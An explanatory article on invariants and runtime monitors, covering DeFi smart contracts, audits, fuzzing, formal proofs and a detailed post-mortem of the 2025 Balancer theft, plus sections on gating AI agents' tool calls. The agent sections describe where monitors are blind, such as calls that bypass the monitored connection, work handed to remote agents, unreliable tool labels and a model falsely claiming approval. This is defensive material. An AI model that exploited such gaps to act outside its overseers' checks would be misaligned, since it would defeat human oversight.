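# Invariant checking and runtime monitors for autonomous AI agents acting on real systems

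## What is an invariant, and what does a runtime monitor do with it?

An invariant is a condition that should hold at a stated point, or at all times, while a system runs. Two invariants of a bank's books are "no account balance is negative" and "the accounts sum to the same total". A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system's actions or states against written rules such as these. Programmers have long used both to catch their own mistakes. In decentralised finance (DeFi), where trading, lending and saving services run as programs on a public blockchain, the same tools must also work against deliberate theft. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, put the losses from attacks on DeFi at more than 5.5 billion dollars by September 2023.

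Researchers have also begun to put monitors around artificial intelligence (AI) agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of holding such agents to rules and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only one step or a short run of steps.

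### Conditions before, after and throughout

Invariants differ in when they must hold. A precondition must hold before an operation starts. Before a payment, for example, the payer must have at least the amount being paid. A postcondition must hold when the operation ends, such as that the payer's balance has fallen by exactly that amount. Other conditions, like the ban on negative balances, must hold for as long as the accounts exist. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as invariants because each is a logical condition tied to a point in a program. One of its real cases is a postcondition for a contract that swaps one token for another through an outside exchange. The contract cancels the swap if it returns less than 99.5 per cent of the amount put in.

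A conserved quantity is a total that permitted actions either leave unchanged or change only by a declared amount. The total money in a bank stays the same when customers pay each other, and a cash deposit of 20 should raise it by exactly 20. Bookkeepers used this principle long before computers. In *The Transaction Concept*, a paper on database design, Gray (1981) described double-entry bookkeeping as self-checking, so that an error shows up at once instead of spreading through the books.

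### Three accounts, 100 units

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara hold 50, 30 and 20 units, and the declared rule is that their balances sum to 100. Ann pays Ben 10 units.

| What happens | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| The payment goes through correctly | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| A bug credits Ben twice | 40 | 50 | 20 | 110 |
| A thief diverts the 10 units to Cara | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

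The double credit breaks the rule, and a monitor that adds up the balances catches it. The total doesn't show which account is wrong, so someone still has to go through the entries. The theft leaves the total at 100, so the same monitor passes it. Checking the total therefore detects the creation or loss of units, but misses wrongful transfers and pairs of errors that cancel, such as 10 units lost in one place and 10 created in another.

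Better arithmetic would not help. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives the general reason. Write *τ* for a trace, the recorded sequence of what happened; obs(*τ*) for the part of it that reaches the monitor; and b(*τ*) for the correct answer to the question the monitor is supposed to settle. An exact monitor is possible if and only if, for every pair of traces that can occur,

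obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) implies b(*τ*) = b(*τ′*).

The correct payment and the theft both leave the total at 100, so a monitor that reads only the total cannot tell them apart. Reading all three balances is not enough either, because 40, 30 and 30 is the right outcome if Ann meant to pay Cara. The monitor also needs Ann's instruction. It can then check a simple precondition, that the recipient is the person the payer named. Bobadilla and colleagues accordingly sort their invariants into eight families, with ledger conservation in one and access control, the rules about who may do what, in another.

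The rule also has to specify when it applies. A payment takes two steps, a debit and a credit, and between them the accounts hold only 90 units. A monitor that checked at every instant would flag every valid payment, so this rule has to apply at the end of a payment.

### What a monitor can do about a violation

Ferrando defines a monitor as having an internal state, a rule for updating that state with each new event, and a verdict that depends on the state. For the three accounts, the state could be a running sum of credits minus debits, which should be zero whenever a payment ends but is +10 after the double credit.

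How the monitor responds to a violation is a separate choice. In the double-credit example, it can log the violation, which leaves Ben with 50 units. It can alert a person, who may or may not act before Ben spends the extra 10. If it is a gate, meaning a monitor that decides whether an action may go ahead before it takes effect, it can block only the second credit, and the payment ends correctly at 40, 40 and 20. The monitor can also revert the whole payment, which returns the balances to 50, 30 and 20, so Ann has to pay again. Or it can halt the bank, which prevents all spending, including of the extra units, but leaves the wrong balance in place until someone corrects it. DeFi uses most of these responses. Chen and colleagues mention Forta, a network of bots that watch a blockchain and raise alerts, as well as checks inside the contracts themselves, which they call invariant guards or circuit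 breakers.

The stronger responses do more harm when the monitor is wrong. A false block, in which the monitor stops a legitimate action, affects one customer, while a mistaken halt affects all of them. A monitor can also halt a system by accident. Ferrando gives the example of a rule that no unapproved request is ever made. Blocking such a request prevents its effect, but the attempt has already broken the rule, and nothing later can undo that. A monitor that blocks whenever the rule is broken will then refuse all later requests, including approved ones. Ferrando's remedy is to judge each new request against the effects that have actually occurred and to record the failed attempt separately.

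A monitor also cannot block an action unless the software holds it back until the monitor returns a decision. Some software only reports actions to the monitor, which is not enough to prevent them. Even a well-placed monitor that can block actions cannot enforce every possible rule.

### Smart contracts and all-or-nothing transactions

A blockchain is a public database that many computers share and keep in agreement. Ethereum, the blockchain Chen and Bobadilla both studied, adds a shared computer to the database. *Technical intro to Ethereum* explains that every participating machine, or node, keeps a copy of that computer's state. The nodes check and carry out each computation a user requests. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Users pay for computation in units called gas, so every added check costs them more.

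The sample contract in *Introduction to smart contracts*, part of Ethereum's documentation, is a vending machine for cupcakes. Two lines beginning with "require" set preconditions for a purchase: the buyer must send at least 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, per cupcake, and the machine must have enough cupcakes in stock. If either precondition fails, the sale does not happen.

A transaction is a request to run such code together with the change that results, and it either takes effect completely or not at all. Ordinary databases have had this property for decades. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, illustrates it with a bank transfer from Alice to Bob, in which a crash halfway must not leave Bob with 100 dollars that never left Alice's account. A program can also abort its own transaction when the data look wrong, using a command that Gray already described. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi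 and Mushegian, 2017) proposed the Ethereum instruction for this, which stops execution, rolls back the state changes made so far and returns an error message. Before that, a contract could cancel its work only by running out of gas or by executing an invalid instruction, and both used up all the gas the user had supplied.

Smart contracts are close to ideal for enforcing an invariant because a contract can do the work first, check the result, and undo everything if a condition fails. However, when one contract calls another and the inner one reverts, the outer one receives a failure signal and may continue, so the whole transaction reverts only if the failure reaches the outermost call. A contract also cannot revert a transaction once the network has recorded it, so a bot that raises an alarm a minute later cannot undo the effects.

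### An invariant in daily use: x times y must not fall

Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts, uses such a check. Each trading pair has a pool holding a quantity *x* of one token and *y* of another, and anyone can swap one token for the other directly with the pool, without an order book or dealer. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020) write in *Uniswap v2 Core* that each pool in the first version maintains the invariant that the product of the two reserves, *xy*, cannot decrease. Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente note in *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* that several mainstream exchanges of this type use the same model.

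Suppose a pool holds 100 X and 100 Y, so the product is 10,000, and there are no fees. A trader who puts in 25 X can take out 20 Y, because the pool then holds 125 X and 80 Y, and 125 × 80 = 10,000. If the trader tried to take 21 Y, the product would fall to 125 × 79 = 9,875, and the contract would revert the trade. A trader who instead puts in 100 X gets only 50 Y, because 200 × 50 = 10,000. Larger trades therefore get worse rates, and no trade can empty the pool.

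The real contract also charges 0.3 per cent of what comes in. With subscript 0 for the reserves before the trade and 1 for those after it, it enforces

(x₁ − 0.003 · x_in) · (y₁ − 0.003 · y_in) ≥ x₀ · y₀.

For the payment of 25 X, the first bracket is 125 − 0.075 = 124.925, so at least 80.05 Y must remain and the trader receives about 19.95 Y. The true product is then 125 × 80.05, or roughly 10,006, and the increase belongs to the people who supplied the pool's tokens. Trades may raise the product but never lower it, so it is not strictly conserved. The rule covers only trades, because suppliers legitimately lower the product when they withdraw their tokens.

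Uniswap v2 relies on all-or-nothing execution for a design that would be unsafe without it. The pool can send out its tokens first, let the trader's own program use them elsewhere, and check the inequality only at the end. If the trader has not returned the tokens or paid enough for them by then, the contract reverts the entire transaction, including whatever the trader did in between.

Like the total of 100, the rule misses some problems. It protects the pool but not the trader. If someone pays 25 X and takes only 1 Y, the product is 12,375 and the check passes. The rule also doesn't keep the price fixed. After the trade without fees, one X is worth 80/125 = 0.64 Y at the margin, down from 1 Y. Another contract that uses the pool as its price oracle, meaning its source for an asset's price, will read the new price. Attackers have deliberately moved prices to steal from such contracts, and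 the exchange's own invariant holds throughout this kind of attack.

### AI agents, tool calls and traces

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task and a list of tools, requests one of the tools, receives the result, and chooses its next request. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that defines which inputs it accepts. A tool call is a request to run a tool with particular inputs, for instance to delete the file at a given location. The model only produces the request. Other software carries it out, and a gate can sit between the model and that software.

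*Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing written policies on agents, follows the usual sequence. Its monitor keeps the trace as a list of completed tool calls. When the agent proposes a new call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the list without a result and tests the extended list against the policy. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns a reason. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor records the call in the trace with its result. Because the trace includes earlier calls, the policy can have rules about order. In Ferrando's example, an agent that repairs computer systems may apply a fix only after an approval and a recent checkpoint. He adds that the model's own statement that someone has approved the fix is not evidence of approval.

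The gate also needs information about what each tool does, and the supplier's labels are an unreliable source. The Model Context Protocol lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the labels as hints that help decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual guarantees.

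### What a blockchain offers and an agent's surroundings often lack

The largest difference is the ability to revert. Gray already set apart what he called real actions, which nobody can undo, giving cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. Many of an agent's actions are of this sort. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that an email cannot be unsent. A second email with an apology compensates for the first but does not revert it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists the conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's user must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A deleted private file with a saved copy can meet all of these conditions, but a public message that people have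 read fails the last one. Restoring a file from even a good backup can do damage, because it erases whatever a colleague has added since.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 real tools on a five-step scale. They put 333 in the most harmless class and 115 of the remaining 203 in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and that share could easily shift. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the ratings, he agreed with only 75. But he moved 67 of the others towards "harder to undo" and only six the other way. Research on agents still rarely deals with undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

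A smart contract can act, inspect the result and cancel, but a monitor checking an email tool has to decide from the recipient and the text before the message is sent. *Soteria* tests some rules that depend on the tool's output again after the tool has run, but by then the email has been sent. An agent that edits files or a database can often work inside something like a transaction, which lets its changes be undone. *Cordon* (2026) uses this approach. It undoes local changes when a task goes wrong, and holds back messages and network requests until it has checked them.

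A blockchain also exposes its full state. A contract that checks whether balances sum to the right total can read those balances, and every node reads the same ones. (Facts from outside the blockchain, such as the price of wheat, reach a contract only through an oracle.) An agent's surroundings, by contrast, are spread over mailboxes, company databases and other firms' services. A monitor receives events only from the places where someone has installed it. Ferrando notes that it misses calls that bypass the monitored connection and everything that happens inside a remote agent to which the first agent has handed a task. Often nobody could compute the total that a conservation rule would need.

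Ethereum's public history is useful mainly to those who write the rules. Because Ethereum keeps every past transaction, Bobadilla and colleagues could rerun 108,637 of them against contracts with an added invariant and count how many legitimate ones behaved differently. No comparable record exists for agents, whose traces sit in private logs with whatever detail the developer chose to keep. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applied formal monitors to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, concluded that the monitors' value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

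## How do auditors and testers look for broken invariants before code goes live?

Developers usually cannot change a smart contract once it is on the blockchain, so most of the search for broken invariants happens before launch. Auditors read the code, testing tools run it with many random inputs, and some projects also pay for a mathematical proof that a condition always holds.

### What an audit delivers

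A smart contract audit is a review of a project's code by outside specialists, usually before launch or a major upgrade. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The auditors compare the code with what it is supposed to do. They run static analysis, in which a tool scans the code for common errors without executing it, and then execute the code in a controlled environment to see how it behaves. They also examine the economics, such as whether a lending service demands enough collateral to cover defaults. The developers fix the problems the auditors found, and the auditors test again. In eight audits by the security firm Dedaub, described in Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*, two to four people spent between 4 and 30 working days reviewing from a few hundred to more than 12,000 lines of code.

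A smart contract auditor gives the client a list of problems, each with a severity rating and notes on the fix, but not the formal opinion that a financial auditor gives under an established standard. Landsman and colleagues point out that smart contract auditing has no licensing and no universally accepted standard, and that audits are typically voluntary.

An audit also covers only its scope, which is the files and the version of the code that the client asked the auditors to review. The settings a project chooses when it deploys the code can fall outside that scope. KelpDAO, a project whose token moves between blockchains, suffered a theft that OpenZeppelin, another audit firm, traced to one such setting. None of the project's audits had covered the setting, and the contracts themselves had run as written. A clean report therefore means that a few people, working for a few weeks, found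 no further serious problem in one version of some of the code.

Many projects also offer bounties, which are payments to any independent researcher who reports a bug. Landsman and colleagues found that firms paid a fixed fee carry out over 91 per cent of audits before launch, while bounty hunters account for 77 per cent of audits after launch.

### Random calls against a stated property

An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether the balances are 40, 40 and 20 after Ann pays Ben 10 units. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for testing Haskell programs. A programmer could state that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and QuickCheck would test this on a hundred random lists.

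A flaw in a smart contract may show up only after earlier calls have changed the balances, so the tools for smart contracts generate whole sequences of calls. Take the three accounts again, with 50, 30 and 20 units, and suppose the double credit happens only when a payment empties the payer's account. (The code that closes an empty account might post the last credit a second time.) The ordinary test passes, because Ann still has 40 units left. A property-based test would go like this:

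1. The programmer states the property: after every call, the balances sum to 100.
2. The tool sets up fresh accounts and makes random payments between them.
3. After each call it adds up the balances, and it stops if the sum is wrong.
4. It then shrinks the failing sequence, which means cutting it down to the calls that matter.

| Random call | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
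| Cara pays Ben 5 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |
| Ann tries to pay Cara 60, and the contract refuses | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |
| Ben pays Ann 12 | 62 | 23 | 15 | 100 |
| Cara pays Ann 15 | 92 | 23 | 0 | 115 |

To shrink this, the tool deletes one call at a time and runs the rest again from the start. Removing the refused payment still leaves the sum at 115, and so does removing Ben's payment. But without Cara's payment of 5 the failure disappears, because her last payment then leaves 5 units in her account. The two remaining calls are Cara paying Ben 5 and then paying Ann 15. Lowering either amount also makes the failure disappear, so the tool stops there, with two calls that are much easier to debug than several hundred. Cara paying Ann all 20 units at once would cause the same failure in one call, but a tool that only deletes calls and lowers numbers won't find it.

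Random payments are likely to hit the exact balance when the range of possible amounts is small. If the amounts are whole numbers from 1 to 100, each call has a one in a hundred chance, and the probability that 500 calls all miss is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. But amounts on Ethereum can be as large as about 10⁷⁷, so random guessing would practically never work. Testing tools improve the odds by reusing numbers that appear in the code and by building new call sequences from earlier ones that reached new parts of the code.

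A tool that feeds a program random inputs in this way is called a fuzzer. The security firm Trail of Bits makes two for smart contracts: Echidna, which is written in Haskell like QuickCheck, and the newer Medusa, which runs many tests in parallel. Foundry, a popular toolkit for Ethereum developers, has a similar built-in feature called invariant tests. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* recommends that developers write down all their invariants about rounding, defend each with an informal proof, and then fuzz them. The firm considers fuzzing the most effective technique for testing invariants, though it has an interest in promoting its own tools.

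### Proof over all inputs

Formal verification doesn't depend on luck. Someone writes a specification, and a program tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input. For the ledger, let *a* and *b* be the balances of payer and recipient, and *m* the payment. Correct code gives

(*a* − *m*) + (*b* + *m*) = *a* + *b*,

so a payment never changes the total. The total starts at 100, and therefore stays at 100 after any number of payments. In the faulty code the case *m* = *a* breaks the equation. The payer ends with 0 and the recipient with *b* + 2*a*, which is *a* units too many.

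The prover from the company Certora automates this kind of argument for smart contracts. It translates the code and the rule into a logical formula that has a solution only if some call breaks the rule, then passes the formula to a solver. If the solver finds a solution, such as *a* = *m* = 1, the developer gets a concrete example of the bug. If it shows there is none, the rule holds. The solver can also run out of time before reaching either result.

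Even a successful proof shows only that the code follows the rules people wrote down. A prover can confirm that balances sum to 100 in a contract that still lets a thief divert Ann's payment to Cara. Provers also rely on simplifications. They commonly follow a loop for only a fixed number of rounds and make assumptions about other contracts the code calls. Trail of Bits suggests aiming fuzzers at these simplified parts.

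Writing specifications and proofs takes a lot of expert time, which AI has started to reduce. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no developer tools. Over six months, the firm's AI agents built the missing tools, including a model of the system in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean work produced 95 checked correctness proofs for a large component of Miden's core library. The tools also exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

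### How flaws get through

Often nobody has written down the property that matters. "Rounding must favour the protocol" is a standard invariant in DeFi, but Trail of Bits now considers it insufficient because it misses edge cases that arise over several operations in a row. Developers can look for gaps with mutation testing, in which a tool inserts errors into the code and checks whether any test fails. This finds code that the tests don't properly check, but it can't supply a requirement that nobody thought of.

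A fuzzer can also check the right property but never reach a state that violates it. If the ledger's bug had appeared only when two accounts were empty at once, or when a balance had one particular value out of 10⁷⁷, the random payments above might have run for weeks without triggering it.

Tolerances can cause a less obvious problem by hiding small errors that add up. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so divisions round, and testers often allow for small errors. If the ledger test lets each call shift the total by one unit, 1,000 calls can shift it by 1,000 units and the test still passes. Comparing the total with the original 100 would catch this. Trail of Bits warns that an error of one wei, the smallest unit of ether, may look trivial when a fuzzer first reports it, but may be profitable to exploit in a pool that holds little money and has particular settings.

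Tests and audits also go out of date as code changes. An update may require a function that rounds up to round down instead, but Trail of Bits commonly sees projects build a set of fuzz tests and then stop maintaining it. In November 2025, thieves took more than 100 million dollars from the exchange Balancer. Balancer had added the vulnerable pools outside the scope of OpenZeppelin's audits, according to OpenZeppelin's own account (Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2025).

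### How many exploited projects had been audited?

In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues studied 181 attacks between April 2018 and April 2022. Of the 189 flaws that attackers used, 140 were in unaudited projects and 43 in audited ones, which leaves six unaccounted for. The audit reports had mentioned the flaw in only 7 of the 43 audited cases, and developers had not dealt with it in at least three of those. In 11 cases, the auditors had looked for the flaw and missed it. The other 25 reports did not mention it, so auditors more often failed to look for a flaw, or at least to write about it, than looked for it and missed it.

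Halborn, a firm that sells audits, examined the 100 largest DeFi hacks from 2014 to 2024. Only 20 per cent of the hacked services had been audited, and these accounted for 10.8 per cent of the money lost. However, 44 per cent of the attacks took place off the blockchain, for example through compromised accounts, where a review of contract code would not have helped. In another Halborn summary, 34 per cent of attacks were on unaudited contracts and a further 38 per cent were outside the scope of an audit, which would leave 28 per cent for code that auditors had reviewed. The two summaries are hard to reconcile, and the figures clearly depend heavily on what is counted.

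These shares also mean little unless we know how common audits are. Landsman and colleagues found that 46 per cent of 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025 had hired an auditor. Comparing this with Halborn's 20 per cent doesn't show that audits prevent most hacks, because the two samples cover different years and very different sizes of theft. In Landsman and colleagues' sample, audited protocols suffered more hacks than unaudited ones, probably because riskier projects are more likely to buy an audit. When they compared audited protocols with similar unaudited ones, they found no significant difference.

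The study also used an August 2022 FBI warning that urged investors to check for audits, which pushed some projects into getting one. Again, it found no effect of audits on hacks. This is weak evidence, since the warning's effect on audit rates only just reached statistical significance. Audits by the largest firms were associated with fewer hacks in some of the analyses, but not in one that corrected for which projects get audited. Attackers hit only about 200 of the protocols, so these methods could miss a moderate benefit from audits.

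### How many flaws do AI auditors find?

The best-known test, EVMbench, uses 117 serious flaws from 40 earlier human audits, mostly public competitions (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). An AI agent receives the code, and its detection score depends on how many of those flaws it finds. Other findings don't affect the score, because OpenAI can't reliably tell new discoveries from false alarms. An agent could therefore score well even if it gives developers many false reports.

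The best detection rate was 45.6 per cent in the original tests and 47.5 per cent in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), which tried a wider range of agents. Most of the flaws were public before the models came out, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Peng and colleagues therefore added 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested, and the best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws behind them. Memorisation can't explain that result, although each of these cases had only one flaw to find. OpenZeppelin (2026) also found errors in the answer key, including at least four listed flaws that it says nobody could exploit.

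Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports a score of 67 per cent for the company's own tool. Many others have written instructions to help general-purpose agents with audits. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 83 sets of these instructions and found that they cover many types of flaw, but unevenly.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, harder benchmark built from 541 real exploits. Agents received the contracts as deployed, about a fifth of them without readable source code, and had to name both the faulty function and the type of flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.5 per cent.

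These models are already out of date, and the scores have risen quickly. In June 2026 and again about four months later, Mansouri gave agents the code from Dedaub's eight old audits. On the six audits of contracts in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the median agent found 23 per cent of the serious bugs the first time and 45 per cent the second. All the agents together found 73 per cent. The sample is small, at 22 serious bugs, and Mansouri ran each agent only once.

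Across all eight audits, the agents together found 6 of 8 critical bugs and 11 of 14 high-severity ones, but only 15 of 39 medium-severity ones. The medium-severity bugs they missed were mostly in business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. To find such a bug, an agent first has to work out what the project is supposed to guarantee, which people also find difficult when writing invariants. The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's human auditors had missed, two of them high-severity and none critical.

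## Why did audited protocols still lose their money?

On 3 November 2025, attackers stole about 121 million dollars from Balancer, an exchange whose code four audit firms had reviewed. One of the firms had proved that nobody could create new shares in Balancer's stable pools without adding assets, but the attackers didn't need to break that property. In most of the other large thefts below, a suitable check existed, but it ran at the wrong moment, contained a mistake or was missing from one function. Two thefts from late 2026 are harder for contract rules to handle, because the software received a forged price in one and a valid signature in the other.

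### What Balancer's invariant measured

Most of the robbed pools were Composable Stable Pools in Balancer's second version. They hold tokens that should trade at par or at a known exchange rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether deposited elsewhere. Uniswap's formula would suit such tokens badly. In the earlier example, a trader got only 50 Y for 100 X, which would be a poor rate for tokens of nearly equal value. Balancer's stable pools use a different formula, so that even large trades change the price little.

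The quantity that this formula holds steady is called *D*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) describes it as the pool's virtual total value. People who supply tokens to the pool receive shares in it, known as Balancer Pool Tokens, and the price of a share is roughly

price of one share ≈ *D* / number of shares.

If *D* is 1,000 and there are 1,000 shares, a share costs 1 unit. If an error then lowers *D* to 800, a share costs 0.80 units, and someone who owes the pool 100 shares can buy them for 80 units instead of 100. The other shareholders bear the loss.

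Unlike Uniswap v2, Balancer's pools did not check their invariant after a trade. They used *D* to calculate how much a trader had to pay, and relied on that payment to keep *D* unchanged.

### Why the error mattered only in a nearly empty pool

The standard rule is to round in the protocol's favour, which means rounding a trader's payment up and the amount the trader receives down. Balancer's developers followed this rule almost everywhere, except in one function that converted token amounts to a common scale before a trade and always rounded down.

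Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains why this was wrong for one kind of trade. In such a trade, the trader names the exact amount to receive and the pool calculates the payment. The pool rounded the requested amount down before calculating the payment, so it charged for slightly less than it handed over, and *D* ended up slightly too low.

With invented numbers, suppose that one unit of a token counts as 1.25 units of value:

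| Units the trader takes | True value | Value the pool charges for | Undercharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,003 | 1,250,003.75 | 1,250,003 | 0.00006 per cent |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 20 per cent |

The pool loses 0.75 units in both cases. In the first row nobody would notice the loss, and the trader would spend far more on gas than they gained. In the second row the trader gets a 20% discount. The amounts are still tiny because contracts count in very small fractions of a token, but if the pool holds only a few units, an error of that size changes *D* substantially.

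Pools holding millions of dollars don't normally shrink to a handful of units, but two features of Balancer's design made this possible. First, a Composable Stable Pool treated its own shares as a token that people could trade in the pool. This let traders get around the pool's minimum size, according to Balancer's preliminary report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist*. Second, Balancer let users combine many trades in one transaction and settle only the net result at the end. A trader could therefore owe shares they had never held, and the pool could briefly be almost empty mid-transaction.

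The attackers used that moment to repeat the small undercharge many times, until *D* had fallen so far that the shares they owed were cheap to buy. This would have failed in a well-filled pool, where, according to Brener and colleagues, the invariant calculation would have rejected such large shifts in the balances.

Settling at the end can be safe. Uniswap v2 also sends out tokens first and checks later, but its final check covers the pool's reserves. Balancer's final check covered only whether the trader had settled their debts, and by then those debts cost too little to settle.

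### What the auditors had and had not reviewed

Balancer's developers had considered the rounding. In a comment next to the function, they described its impact as "expected to be minimal", and in an earlier version they added that there was no error unless someone overrode the scaling factors. That was right at the time, because the factors only adjusted for different numbers of decimals, and multiplying by a power of ten leaves no fraction to round.

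Brener and colleagues date the change to 16 July 2021, when a new type of pool began to include exchange rates in the factors, like the 1.25 in the table. Balancer extended this to its linear pools on 1 September and, on 20 September, to the pools later called Composable Stable Pools, which were hit hardest. OpenZeppelin's second audit ran from 23 August to 10 September and covered neither the linear pools nor the Composable Stable Pools.

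Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. In April 2021, before the flaw existed, its fuzzer found other rounding problems, and the firm wrote Balancer a guide to rounding directions. In October it found the flaw itself, in the linear pools. It couldn't tell whether the flaw was exploitable there, so it reported "undetermined severity" and recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every calculation. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the Composable Stable Pools, but the pools' math library was explicitly out of scope.

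Few people considered rounding dangerous in 2021. OpenZeppelin had audited older Balancer code and rated rounding in users' favour as low severity, although it added that exploiting the errors could pay "under extreme conditions". Opinions changed in 2023, when a rounding flaw emptied the lending service Hundred Finance. The same flaw caused one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* also describes a rounding flaw in Balancer's own linear pools, which endangered about 20 per cent of the 1 billion dollars then in Balancer. Balancer paid the finder 1 million dollars. By November 2025, this kind of bug was therefore familiar, and the code had been running for four years.

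Certora's review is the most instructive for anyone who writes invariants. In 2022 the firm used its prover on Balancer's stable pools and established two properties:

- The share balances of all users never add up to more than the recorded number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Both resemble the rule that three accounts must sum to 100. They rule out shares that appear from nowhere, but place no limit on how cheaply a trader can buy the pool's tokens. Certora now names two further properties that it believes would have exposed the flaw:

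- Swapping one token for another and back again never leaves the trader with more than at the start.
- No operation by a user lowers the value of a share.

Neither requires knowledge of this attack. The second is much like Uniswap's rule, but applied to each share instead of the whole pool, and a developer could have written it in 2021.

Even with these properties, the prover might not have found the bug in 2022. Certora had simplified the pool's arithmetic to keep the proofs manageable, and the firm acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. Certora did prove the round-trip property for the third version of Balancer, where every calculation has an explicit rounding direction, but again only for a simplified pool. The full contracts were too complex to prove, so the firm added ordinary tests to cover what the proofs did not.

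### An alert within minutes, and pools that nobody could pause

The monitors did their part quickly. The following times are in UTC and come mainly from Rekt News' *Balancer* and from Certora:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:40 to 07:48 | The attack begins (accounts differ by a few minutes) |
| 07:46 | Hypernative, a monitoring company, registers the first abnormal trades |
| About 08:07 | Balancer has paused every newer pool that it can pause |
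| About 08:15 | The security firm PeckShield warns Balancer in public |
| 08:39 | The first copycat attack |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error |

Even by the earliest estimate of when the attack started, the first alert came within about six minutes. But PeckShield counted $70.8 million gone by around 08:20. The attackers also made their transactions hard to interpret. The first transaction in each attack showed no profit because it left the stolen tokens credited to the attackers inside Balancer's vault, and they withdrew the tokens in a second transaction. BlockSec thinks they did this to avoid detection, and recommends that monitors look at related transactions together.

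People also needed time to understand what was happening. The Record reported that security experts blamed faulty access control, and Certora, which began investigating at 08:15, took two and a quarter hours to find the real cause. But Balancer didn't need to know the cause to pause a pool. The bigger obstacle was that it could no longer pause most of the affected pools.

Balancer's pools had an emergency stop that expired some time after launch, so that users would not have to trust the team with a permanent power to freeze their money. The stop was still available for the newest pools, known as v6, but it had expired for the v5 pools, which suffered most of the damage. Balancer had faced the same problem in August 2023, when it told users that it could not pause pools with a known vulnerability, as reported in The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability*.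 An attacker then exploited some of those pools.

Other exchanges that used copies of Balancer's code had the same flaw. Rekt News counts 27 copies, and Balancer's preliminary report lists nine affected blockchains, including those where only a copy was running. The first attack was easy to imitate because the attacker had left a helper program with readable source code on the blockchain.

Some other parties had powers to intervene that Balancer lacked. StakeWise, which issues a token that one of the robbed pools held, has a group of keyholders who can act jointly in an emergency. About 90 minutes after the attack began, they took back about 19 million dollars of the token from the thief's accounts. The validators of Berachain, who confirm its transactions, stopped the entire blockchain, and the operator of a friendly bot returned about 12 million dollars. A freeze on Sonic, another blockchain,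 was less successful, and CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* notes that someone got around it and moved the 3.3 million dollars.

Published estimates of Balancer's loss range from over 100 million dollars to PeckShield's 128.6 million. In its post-mortem, Balancer reported that 121.1 million dollars was stolen and 45.7 million was "protected or recovered", according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The 45.7 million appears to include 19.3 million that never left the v6 pools because Balancer paused them in time. Without that money, the total is 26.4 million, or about 22 per cent of the amount stolen.

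A proposal to Balancer's token holders supports the lower figure. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, list about 8 million dollars in rescued funds, plus 19.7 million that StakeWise handled separately. About half of the 8 million came from pools that Certora and Balancer emptied before any attacker reached them. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reported that the company behind the exchange announced in March 2026 that it was closing, although the exchange would continue.

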